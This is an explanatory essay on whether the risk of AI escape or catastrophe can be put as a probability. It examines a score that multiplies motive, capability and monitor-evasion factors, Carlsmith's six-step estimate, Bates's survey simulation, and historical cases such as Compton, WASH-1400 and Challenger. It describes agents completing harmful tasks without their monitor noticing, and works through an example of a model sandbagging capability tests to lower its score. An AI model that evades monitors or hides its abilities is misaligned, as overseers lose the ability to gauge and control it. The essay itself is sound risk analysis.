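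The scenarios also share their design with the score. The researchers built each scenario by combining one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from their list of 13 aspects, and they chose the harmful actions to match that combination. Some of the tests in the evasion score measure how often a model completes a risky task without its monitor noticing, which is nearly the same as the definition of failure in the scenarios.

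The 0.84 correlation was not guaranteed, because a model might do well on separate tests but be unable to combine the skills over a long task. Still, it is weaker evidence than a correlation with events that somebody else defined. An exam board that tests algebra and geometry separately will probably find that the marks predict results on questions that combine the two, but it will learn much less about which pupils will make good engineers.

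Real incidents would be a harder test of the score. Developers could calculate scores before release, record later incidents, and check whether high-scoring models caused more of them. However, the score describes a model and not the organisation around it, so none of the 13 aspects covers the unsolvable tasks or the staff decision that contributed to the Hugging Face break-in.

Another weakness of the simulations is that GPT-4.1 was both the monitor in every case and the judge that decided afterwards whether the agent had done anything harmful. The judge had more information, including a full log and a list of what to look for, but two copies of one model are likely to miss some of the same harmful actions. If both miss one, the case counts as safe.

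### Why the score is not a probability

Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the 400 cases, although no model scored above 0.17. Anyone who read the score as a probability of failure would therefore have underestimated this model's risk in the simulations by nearly half, if not more. The 0.84 correlation couldn't have shown this mismatch, because doubling every score, or dividing every score by a thousand, would leave the correlation unchanged.

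A statistician could fit a line that converts scores into failure rates, much as the Elo formula converts ratings into wins. But the line would predict failures only in these 400 cases with this monitor. The 32% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in everyday work, which could be far less, because the scenarios were designed to provoke harmful behaviour and the instructions in some of them pushed the agent towards it. Nor does it estimate the chance of a lasting loss of control, since each simulated failure ended when the researchers shut down the environment.

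The three factors aren't probabilities either. The motive score is an average of five tendencies, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean a 40% chance that the model has the wrong goal. Averaging can also hide a dangerous tendency. A model that scored 1 for power-seeking and 0 for the other four tendencies would have a motive score of 0.2, the same as a model that scored 0.2 for all five. The first model would presumably be much more dangerous in a job that offered it a chance to gain power.

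The ranking of models can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose model A has factor scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, and model B has 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. These numbers are invented. Model A looks riskier, with 0.120 against 0.105. Now suppose that the researchers make the capability test harder by requiring two tasks in a row instead of one, and that success on the first doesn't affect the second. The middle scores are then squared, and the order reverses:

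| | Model A | Model B | Riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.120 | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105 | A |
| Middle factor squared | 0.6 × 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.048 | 0.3 × 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.074 | B |
| Middle factor minus 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.060 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075 | B |

Neither model has changed. The adjustment in the last row is equally reasonable. If the capability test were multiple choice with five options, a model that guessed would get 20% right, and the researchers might subtract that 20%. Guessing raised Debate's success rate in the same way. Halving every model's capability score, by contrast, would halve both products and keep their order the same.

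Probabilities don't have this problem. If the middle number is the chance of a specified event, its square is the chance of a different event, and there is a fact about which of the two an escape requires. But if the number is a test score between 0 and 1, nothing outside the test settles whether 0.4 or 0.16 is right. Real tests differ at least this much, as the hacking results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed.

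The product of the three factors tracked failure rates on 13 models, which is some evidence for Huang and colleagues' scale. But they don't report whether adding the factors, or squaring one of them, would have predicted the failures just as well. With so few models, several formulas could fit about equally well and still rank the models differently by how dangerous they are.

A model that deliberately hides its abilities can also look safer, even if the tests detect the deception. Suppose its true factor scores are 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion, which multiply to 0.096. If it holds back on the capability tests, its capability score might fall to 0.3. The evasion tests might catch this and raise its score for hiding abilities from 0.2 to 0.7. But that is only one of five evasion aspects, so the evasion factor rises only to 0.5, and the overall score drops to 0.060.

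The separate factor scores are more useful than their product for deciding what to fix. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples aimed at its three worst motives, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Training on all five motives gave the same reduction but lowered the model's average on five benchmarks of general ability from 86.2 to 83.5, compared with 85.7 after the targeted training. When the researchers combined the targeted training with a warning to the monitor about the model's strongest forms of evasion, the failure rate fell to 22%. The training examples were separate from the 400 cases, but both came from the same list of motives, so the improvement may not carry over to motives not on the list.

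### Systems stronger than those tested

Engineers often predict how something large will behave by testing a smaller version. They can apply wind tunnel measurements of a model aircraft to the full-sized one because the physics of air flow determines which quantities must match. An escape probability based on tests of today's AI would need a similar rule to connect weaker systems with a superintelligence.

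The straight lines drawn by Engels and colleagues are an early attempt at such a rule. The most capable model in their experiments was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, so researchers could test the lines by having newer models play the same four games and checking whether the results fall on them. If they do, predictions for the next generation would deserve more trust. Otherwise, the 2025 percentages would be wrong for a gap that researchers can already measure, and there would be little reason to rely on them for a larger one.

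The multiplied score has no rule for stronger systems, and its upper limit makes comparisons with them misleading. For example, a superintelligence might score the maximum of 1 for both capability and evasion but only 0.1 for motive, well below the Qwen models. Its overall score would be 0.10, in the middle of the range for the 13 models tested in 2026. It would be rated a lower risk than several chatbots, even though it could do anything it was inclined to do without any monitor catching it.

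Huang and colleagues expect to replace their tasks as AI improves, which would make it harder for models to reach the maximum score. But scores on the old and new tasks would be on different scales. If a company's models scored 0.17 one year and 0.10 the next, the models might be safer or the tests might be harder. The company would have to run the old models on the new tasks to find out which.

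## Does splitting the risk into steps make the estimate more accurate?

The best-known estimate that multiplies conditional probabilities rather than test scores is Carlsmith's. In 2021, Carlsmith split the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps and estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

### Six steps to 5%

Carlsmith's report is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. A superintelligence would fit this description, but so would some weaker systems. The table gives his probability for each step and shows how many of 1,000 possible futures remain after it.

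| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Futures left |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 650 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 208 |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 54 |
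| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

The product is 5.1%. By an existential catastrophe, Carlsmith means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

Each percentage applies only to the futures that got through the previous steps. The 65% in the fourth row means that a trillion-dollar failure happens in 135 of the 208 futures left after the first three steps. As in the earlier example with three safeguards, the steps therefore don't have to be independent.

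The final answer is wrong if someone uses a step's overall chance instead of its chance given that the earlier steps happened. On Carlsmith's numbers, a trillion-dollar failure happens along this path in 13.5% of all futures. Putting 13.5% in the fourth row instead of 65% would give a final answer of 1.1%, which is nearly five times too low.

Carlsmith thought his 5% should perhaps be a point or two higher, to allow for catastrophes that skip one of the steps. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Raising the fifth step's probability from 40% to 80% would have been enough to bring the estimate above 10%.

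His final figure isn't an escape probability. A loss of control with no clear way back would happen somewhere between the fourth and fifth steps, so on his original numbers its chance along this path is between 5.4% and 13.5%. The final figure also averages over futures in which nobody has a reason to build such systems. A developer that has already built one can treat the first two steps as certain, and multiplying the probabilities of the other four gives 9.9%.

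### Finding the disagreement

The main argument for splitting the risk into steps is that it shows where people disagree. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he gave his own probabilities for a three-step version from the appendix of Carlsmith's report.

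| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems take power from humans, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

Timing explains very little of the gap. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85% for the first step, his total would rise only to 6%. The largest difference is in the last row, and their comments explain why. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so people would probably get no warning on that scale. He also expects society to waste any warning it does get, as he thinks it did with Covid-19. Carlsmith finds the Covid example fairly compelling, but points to how strongly countries reacted to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three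 Mile Island. Comparing only their totals, 5% and 77%, would not have revealed this disagreement about warnings.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's steps. Carlsmith (2023) reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that their overall estimate was 1%. They disagreed with him most about whether trillion-dollar failures would grow into permanent disempowerment, estimating a 5% chance where he had estimated 40%. He moved only slightly towards their view. Splitting the risk into steps showed where they disagreed without settling who was right.

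### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some of Carlsmith's critics think that splitting the risk into steps lowers the estimate. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by listing enough stages that lead to it. His example is statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage, or roughly 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages and betting markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two.

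Trump's success doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, but the markets had seven months of news that Silver lacked when he wrote.

Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier stages going well. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and someone gives each an 80% chance. If those are the right conditional probabilities, the plan has an 11% chance of working. But suppose 80% is only the overall chance of each step, and that the steps share a cause. There is a 60% chance that the team is competent, in which case each step works 98% of the time, and a 40% chance that it isn't, in which case each works 53% of the time. Every step still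 works 80% of the time overall, yet the chance that all ten work is

0.6 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.4 × 0.53¹⁰ ≈ 49%

After five successes, the team is almost certainly competent, so the sixth step should get a 97% chance of success. A forecaster who writes 80% again is multiplying the wrong numbers, even if the form asked for conditional probabilities.

People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, and those who have read about overconfidence may avoid them even more. This bias compounds over many steps. If the correct probability for each of ten steps is 85%, the product is 20%, and a forecaster who lowers each one to 80% cuts the product nearly in half. With three steps, the same adjustment lowers the product only from 61% to 51%.

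Long chains can also leave out other routes to the same result. Arbital points out that Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, never happened because Trump had already won enough delegates. *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it* multiplies nine factors to estimate the danger from AI, and gets a figure well below Carlsmith's. One factor is the chance that the AI has no rivals of its own kind. But the essay acknowledges that several AIs might cooperate, so a catastrophe doesn't strictly require this. The essay treats the factors as independent and the fallacy as a minor concern, arguing that people will adjust each number with the others in mind, but Yudkowsky argues that they adjust too little.

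Soares applies this criticism to Carlsmith. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between those figures, and Soares suspects that it reflects the number of steps more than any fact about AI. He also noticed the effect in his own estimate, which fell from 77% to 69% when he filled in the six-step version off the cuff.

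Soares adds that an outcome tends to look unlikely when it is broken into more requirements than the alternative. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers work on it seriously and competently. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a similar concern, that asking how people might avoid a catastrophe leads to lower risk estimates than asking how they might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

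### Replies to the criticism

Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He warns in his report that people may treat the steps as less related than they are, and notes that multiplying them gives a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. His three-step version comes to 4.6%, about the same as the six-step one, so the extra steps didn't lower his estimate. This is weak evidence, though, because he deliberately kept the versions consistent.

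His main reply to Soares is that some events do require many things to go a certain way, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. For these events, a forecaster should multiply the probabilities of the parts. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that a claim that isn't split into steps can hide how much it requires. He doubts that other routes account for more than half the risk, because nearly every story of AI catastrophe includes most of his steps. If one underlying cause connects several steps, he would make that cause a separate step. In the ten-step example, the first step would be whether the team is competent.

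He also rejects the survival version as it stands, because people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. Multiplying the probabilities of three helpful conditions gives the chance of survival only if all three are necessary.

Carlsmith told Soares he had been thinking about raising his probability for the fifth step, because a trillion dollars of damage may be more closely connected to humans losing power than he had assumed.

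Jeff Kaufman also replied to Yudkowsky, who had singled out his estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as an especially bad example. Kaufman says that his probabilities were conditional, that he included only one route because it was far more likely than the others, and that he would like to see more examples before anyone calls the method a fallacy. A commenter objected that he had probably still not adjusted his probabilities enough. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, cryonics would probably have become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. It is very hard to check about 30 probabilities for connections like this.

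### Splitting failure into alternatives

Splitting can also push an estimate up. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which all six conditions must hold, with a later one by Soares, in which any of several conditions is enough for a catastrophe. If a forecaster lists ten independent ways to fail and gives each a 20% chance, the chance of at least one failure is 89%. A pessimist can raise the estimate by adding ways to fail, just as a sceptic can lower it by adding stages. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* makes this point.

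The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator* is an extreme case. The foundation is a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, and its calculator compares pausing AI development with continuing it openly. It assumes that a pause would only drive development into secret laboratories, which couldn't learn from one another. The default setting has 12 laboratories, each with a 38% chance of causing doom with a superintelligence that doesn't share human goals. Every one of them has to get it right, so the chance of doom is

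1 − 0.62¹² = 99.7%

A button on the page describes the defaults as chosen by Grok 4.2, a chatbot.

The multiplication assumes that the laboratories fail independently, but they would all face the same technical problem. Suppose there is a 36% chance that the problem is very hard, and each laboratory has a 95% chance of failing if it is and a 6% chance otherwise. Any one laboratory still has about a 38% chance of failing, but the chance that at least one of the 12 fails drops to 70%. If they always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 38%.

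The choice of rule matters even more. For open development, the calculator assumes that one open laboratory's success can protect everyone because it would share its method. It also lowers the risk per laboratory to 8%, and with 24 open laboratories and 6 secret ones it returns 9.7%. If one success were also enough for the 12 secret laboratories, and the risk per laboratory stayed at 38%, their chance of doom would fall from 99.7% to about 1 in 110,000. The comparison therefore depends mostly on whether one laboratory's success can stop another laboratory's AI. The page states this assumption but gives no evidence for it.

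### Bates's simulation

Carlsmith gave one number for each step. Alex Bates, a health economist, argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that the uncertainty around those numbers changes the answer. He surveyed 42 people about a version of Carlsmith's steps, and 14 of them called themselves experts at least to some extent. His version drops the 2070 deadline, assumes that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI), and leaves out catastrophes that people deliberately tell an AI to cause. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gives 18.7%.

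Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer picked a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the answers together. A single forecast could therefore combine one person's answer about incentives with another's about containing the AI. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or higher. His headline figure, an average of all 5,000, is 1.6%.

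Low forecasts are common because one low answer makes the product low, and no high answer can make up for it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% leaves the result unchanged. Bates borrowed the method from a paper about why humans haven't detected alien civilisations, where multiplying very uncertain numbers has the same effect.

The result doesn't depend much on who answered or how he split the risk. With only the experts' answers, 35% to 40% of the forecasts were still below 3%. Merging the steps into four made very low forecasts somewhat rarer but hardly changed the main result. According to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the essay won one of the $25,000 third prizes, though the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

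### Which average to use

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Suppose there is an equal chance that the true risk is 1% or 40%. The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean is 20.5%. The odds are 1 to 99 and 40 to 60, so the geometric mean is

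√(1/99 × 40/60) ≈ 0.082

which converts back to a probability of 7.6%.

An insurer that covered 1,000 such cases would expect about 5 claims from the low-risk half and 200 from the high-risk half, or 205 in all. It would have to charge for a risk of 20.5%, and would soon go bankrupt if it charged for the geometric mean of 7.6%. The same reasoning applies to a single decision made before anyone knows the true risk. If a safeguard is worth buying whenever the risk is above 10%, the developer should buy it here, even though the geometric mean is below 10%.

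The arithmetic mean of Bates's 5,000 forecasts is about 9.7%, six times his headline figure of 1.6%. If the forecasts stand for worlds people might be living in, his results show that 1.6% is too low to use as the overall chance of catastrophe. The 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to that chance.

The order of multiplying and averaging matters too. Bates also averaged the answers to each question as odds, and multiplying those averages gave 18.7%. Multiplying first and then averaging the odds gave 1.6%, about a twelfth as much, from the same survey. If the draws are independent, arithmetic means give the same result in either order, apart from small random variation, so simulating the uncertainty doesn't lower the estimate.

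A geometric mean of odds can be a sensible way to combine several people's forecasts of one event, particularly if they are about equally well informed. It is hard to tell from Bates's simulation whether he is combining forecasts of one event. A respondent who answers 5% is giving their own estimate of the risk, so the spread in his results comes from disagreement between people, but he describes it as a spread of possible worlds.

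Bates answers that any single average misses the point, and compares using one to stocking trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs per customer. A low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different policies, so he would spend much more on finding out which one we live in. That is a good reason to look at the whole distribution when there is time to learn more. But a developer who has to decide today must choose one policy without knowing which world they are in, and needs the arithmetic mean to calculate the expected harm.

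Mixing answers from different people can also lower the average estimate, because people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the others. Suppose one respondent gives 90% to both of two steps and another gives 10% to both. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random adds two forecasts of 9%, which lowers the average to 25%. Bates acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

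### Asking for the steps and the total

Bates's survey also included a small test of splitting, because it asked respondents for the overall risk directly.

| Group | Asked directly | Product of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| The 14 experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

The product was about a fifth lower than the direct estimate for the whole group and a quarter lower for the experts. Yudkowsky and Soares would predict a lower product, but this gap is much smaller than a drift towards 1 in 64. Some of it may not be bias, since the direct question also covers catastrophes that skip a step. But the same people answered both kinds of question and may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. Nobody knows the true risk, so the comparison can't show which method is more accurate. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign forecasters to answer directly or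 in steps, on questions whose answers later become known, and score both groups.

The superforecasters' answers show a larger gap, although the questions differ more. They put the chance of all six of Carlsmith's steps happening by 2070 at 1%. *Superforecasting the premises* also reports that they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The product is 2.4%. The extra 130 years could account for the whole difference, so the gap doesn't show that splitting the risk into steps lowered their estimate.

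The forecasters' figures for the separate steps don't multiply to their overall estimate of 1% either. They gave the last three steps 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.5% even if the first three steps are certain. This can happen when someone summarises a group's answers one question at a time, because the typical answer to each question may come from a different person. A developer who collected only the step figures and multiplied them would have reported at most half the forecasters' overall estimate.

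## Can a calculated probability be trusted for a catastrophe that has never happened?

The bow-tie study's 12.8%, Carlsmith's 5.1% and Bates's 1.6% all come from arguments, and an argument can be wrong in ways its error range leaves out. This possibility is called model error, and it is different from uncertainty about the inputs. For common events, people can find such mistakes by comparing predictions with the record, but they can't do that for the escape of a superintelligence, which has never happened.

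### The chance that the argument is wrong

When a report gives the probability of a catastrophe, it gives the probability on condition that the report's own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". The full probability is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million risk of escape, there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The first part of the formula comes to 0.99 in a million. The second is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so the total is about 100 times the calculated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the developer made a mistake, and more careful work on the calculated figure would hardly change it.

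The table applies the same two assumptions to other starting figures.

| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.0100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0101% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.109% |
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 89.1% |

The total risk is at least 0.01%, however small the calculated risk is. Extra uncertainty will mostly raise a risk of one in a million, because almost any other value is higher. This answers an objection that Ord and colleagues considered, that uncertainty could just as well lower a risk as raise it.

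A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Audits of working spreadsheets found errors in around 88% of them. The bow-tie study, which ran its model in Excel, published a severity score that doesn't match its own formula.

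Slips like these are only one kind of flaw. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones, which was a calculation error. When Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, his arithmetic was fine, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet, so the theory was inadequate. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

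P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

The first factor is close to 100% for an asteroid, because the prediction relies on the well-tested theory of gravity. No tested theory predicts what goals a superintelligence will have or how well safeguards will work against it. If the three factors were 70%, 50% and 95%, the argument would have about a one in three chance of being sound. These values are invented, but they are not obviously too low.

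The table is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Ord and colleagues note that model error makes little difference to a moderately high risk, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%, which is true if the argument is very probably sound. But if the bow-tie study has a 50% chance of being flawed, its 12.8% estimate contributes only 6.4 percentage points to the total. The other half of the probability could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points, depending on how dangerous AI is if the study is wrong, so the total could be anywhere from 6.4% to 56.4%. Someone has to estimate that danger without relying on the study.

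### A flaw in a safety report

Tegmark, who wants companies to calculate the Compton constant, once helped find a flaw of this kind. Before the RHIC particle accelerator opened in the United States, some people worried that its collisions could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars.

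The argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake, more than a million times the published risk. In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if such disasters did destroy planets, only people on surviving planets could consider the evidence. Their corrected limit was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw was harmless, but the accelerator's operators had no way of knowing that during those five years.

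Physicists gave a better response to similar worries about the Large Hadron Collider by offering several arguments. Any tiny black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge that would make those produced by cosmic rays stop inside planets and stars. If that were wrong too, the long lives of dense stars would still show that black holes grow slowly or don't form. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are flawed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small, but a reader can be much more confident in three separate arguments than in one.

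AI forecasts rarely have this kind of support. The bow-tie study, for example, checked its result partly against its own inputs.

### Did Compton calculate three in a million?

The Compton constant is named for a calculation that Compton may never have made. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, raised the concern with Compton.

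The famous figure of three in a million comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, after talking to Compton. In the passage, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck continues, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less -- and the project continued." Three in a million was therefore a threshold for stopping, and Buck describes the calculated result only as "slightly less". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also treats the figure as a threshold.

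Other accounts present it as a calculated result and give a different number. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reports that Compton calculated odds slightly below "one in three million", and *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* repeats this. One in three million is nine times smaller than three in one million, and looks like a mistake in copying Buck.

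Probably neither number came from a calculation. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* finds it hard to see how a meaningful calculation could have produced them, though it notes that Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, thought Buck had completely misunderstood. He wrote in a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton hadn't seen his calculations or the better ones that followed.

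Three Manhattan Project physicists wrote the surviving technical report in 1946, a year after the first test, and it contains no probability of disaster. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses always exceeded the gains. Where they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption. They still called for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

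Bethe (1946) explained his confidence. The air around a bomb would reach about 1 million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in the star, the reaction between hydrogen and carbon takes millions of years to use up the carbon, which is at least 10¹⁴ times slower than an explosion. The energies involved were lower than those physicists routinely studied in the laboratory, so Bethe was extrapolating to familiar conditions. Stars provided a separate check, though he admitted that estimates of their temperatures also depended on theory.

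Bethe's "impossible" means P(X|A) = 0, which leaves open the chance that the physics was wrong. He acknowledged in 1946 that some scientists might see a remote chance of that. Nuclear physicists made a serious mistake in 1954, when the Castle Bravo test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An error of that size would not have overturned the ignition argument, which had a margin of 10¹⁴, so that argument deserved more trust than the yield prediction.

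The physicists in Compton's case therefore didn't need a probability, because a law of nature ruled the event out by an enormous margin. An AI developer who cites Compton as a model can't rely on a comparable law, since nobody has found one for superintelligence.

### Reactors and space shuttles

Engineers who do calculate probabilities usually have much more data than AI forecasters. They have still made large mistakes.

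The 1975 US study of reactor safety (WASH-1400) put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The group was sure that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, because the data were thin, the statistics were poor, and common-cause failures were hard to quantify. In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

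Two months later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted. American reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years in total, so the study's figure implied about a 2.5% chance of at least one meltdown. A single accident can't show that the figure was wrong, since events with a 2.5% chance do happen. The study's list of dangers held up better than its overall figure, because it had identified small leaks and operator mistakes as important routes to a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident.

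NASA's estimates for the space shuttle were less accurate still. After the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely they had thought a flight was to end in disaster. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher risks coming from working engineers and the lowest from managers. A risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

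Feynman compared this with the record of earlier rockets. Of about 2,900 launches, 121 had failed, or roughly 1 in 24. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that great care might achieve 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* didn't support the managers' figure either, since by the rule of three, 24 flights without a failure rule out only risks above about 12%.

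Managers had also misread warnings. On earlier flights, hot gas had burned a third of the way through some of the rubber seals in the rocket boosters. The managers took this as a safety factor of three, because the seals had not burned all the way through. Feynman objected that the designers hadn't expected the seals to burn at all, so any burning showed that nobody understood what was happening. If a monitor stopped an escape attempt, an AI developer could make the same mistake by taking this as evidence of a wide safety margin.

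*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the evidence for *Challenger* and for AI differs only in degree, because the shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either. They had none for the shuttle itself, but they did have thousands of earlier rocket launches, measurements of how rubber behaves in the cold, and seals they could examine after each flight. WASH-1400 used failure records for pumps and valves. AI forecasters have no earlier superintelligences to study and no agreed theory of how one would behave, and unlike a seal or a valve, the system may plan against its safeguards. If reactor engineers with failure records could not tell whether their total was too high or too low, an AI developer needs a very good reason to claim a narrower range.

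### Three ways to justify a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for forecasts of human extinction caused by AI.

Inductive estimates rely on past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always takes judgment. For car accidents, a different choice might change the answer by 20%. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these involved building or losing control of a superintelligence.

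The choice of reference class can change the answer enormously. In a comment on *AI Might Kill Everyone*, an essay that puts the risk of doom at a few per cent, a reader points out that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. That suggests a 1 in 100,000 risk of human extinction per decade, and the commenter's own estimate for the next ten years is 1 in 10 million. Someone else could choose the other human species that once lived alongside *Homo sapiens*, such as the Neanderthals. All of them are extinct, though scientists still dispute why. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects many such comparisons and separates yearly risks, such as an asteroid strike, from the risk of a one-time event, such as the creation of a new technology. The two are easy to mix up. The mammal figure, for example, is a yearly risk from a period in which no species built a superintelligence,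 so it doesn't measure the risk of building one.

The deductive way relies on a trusted model, and asteroids are the best example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Nuclear test data help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. With AI, the main unknowns are technical progress and how governments respond. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a perfect estimate would not settle whether people could control it.

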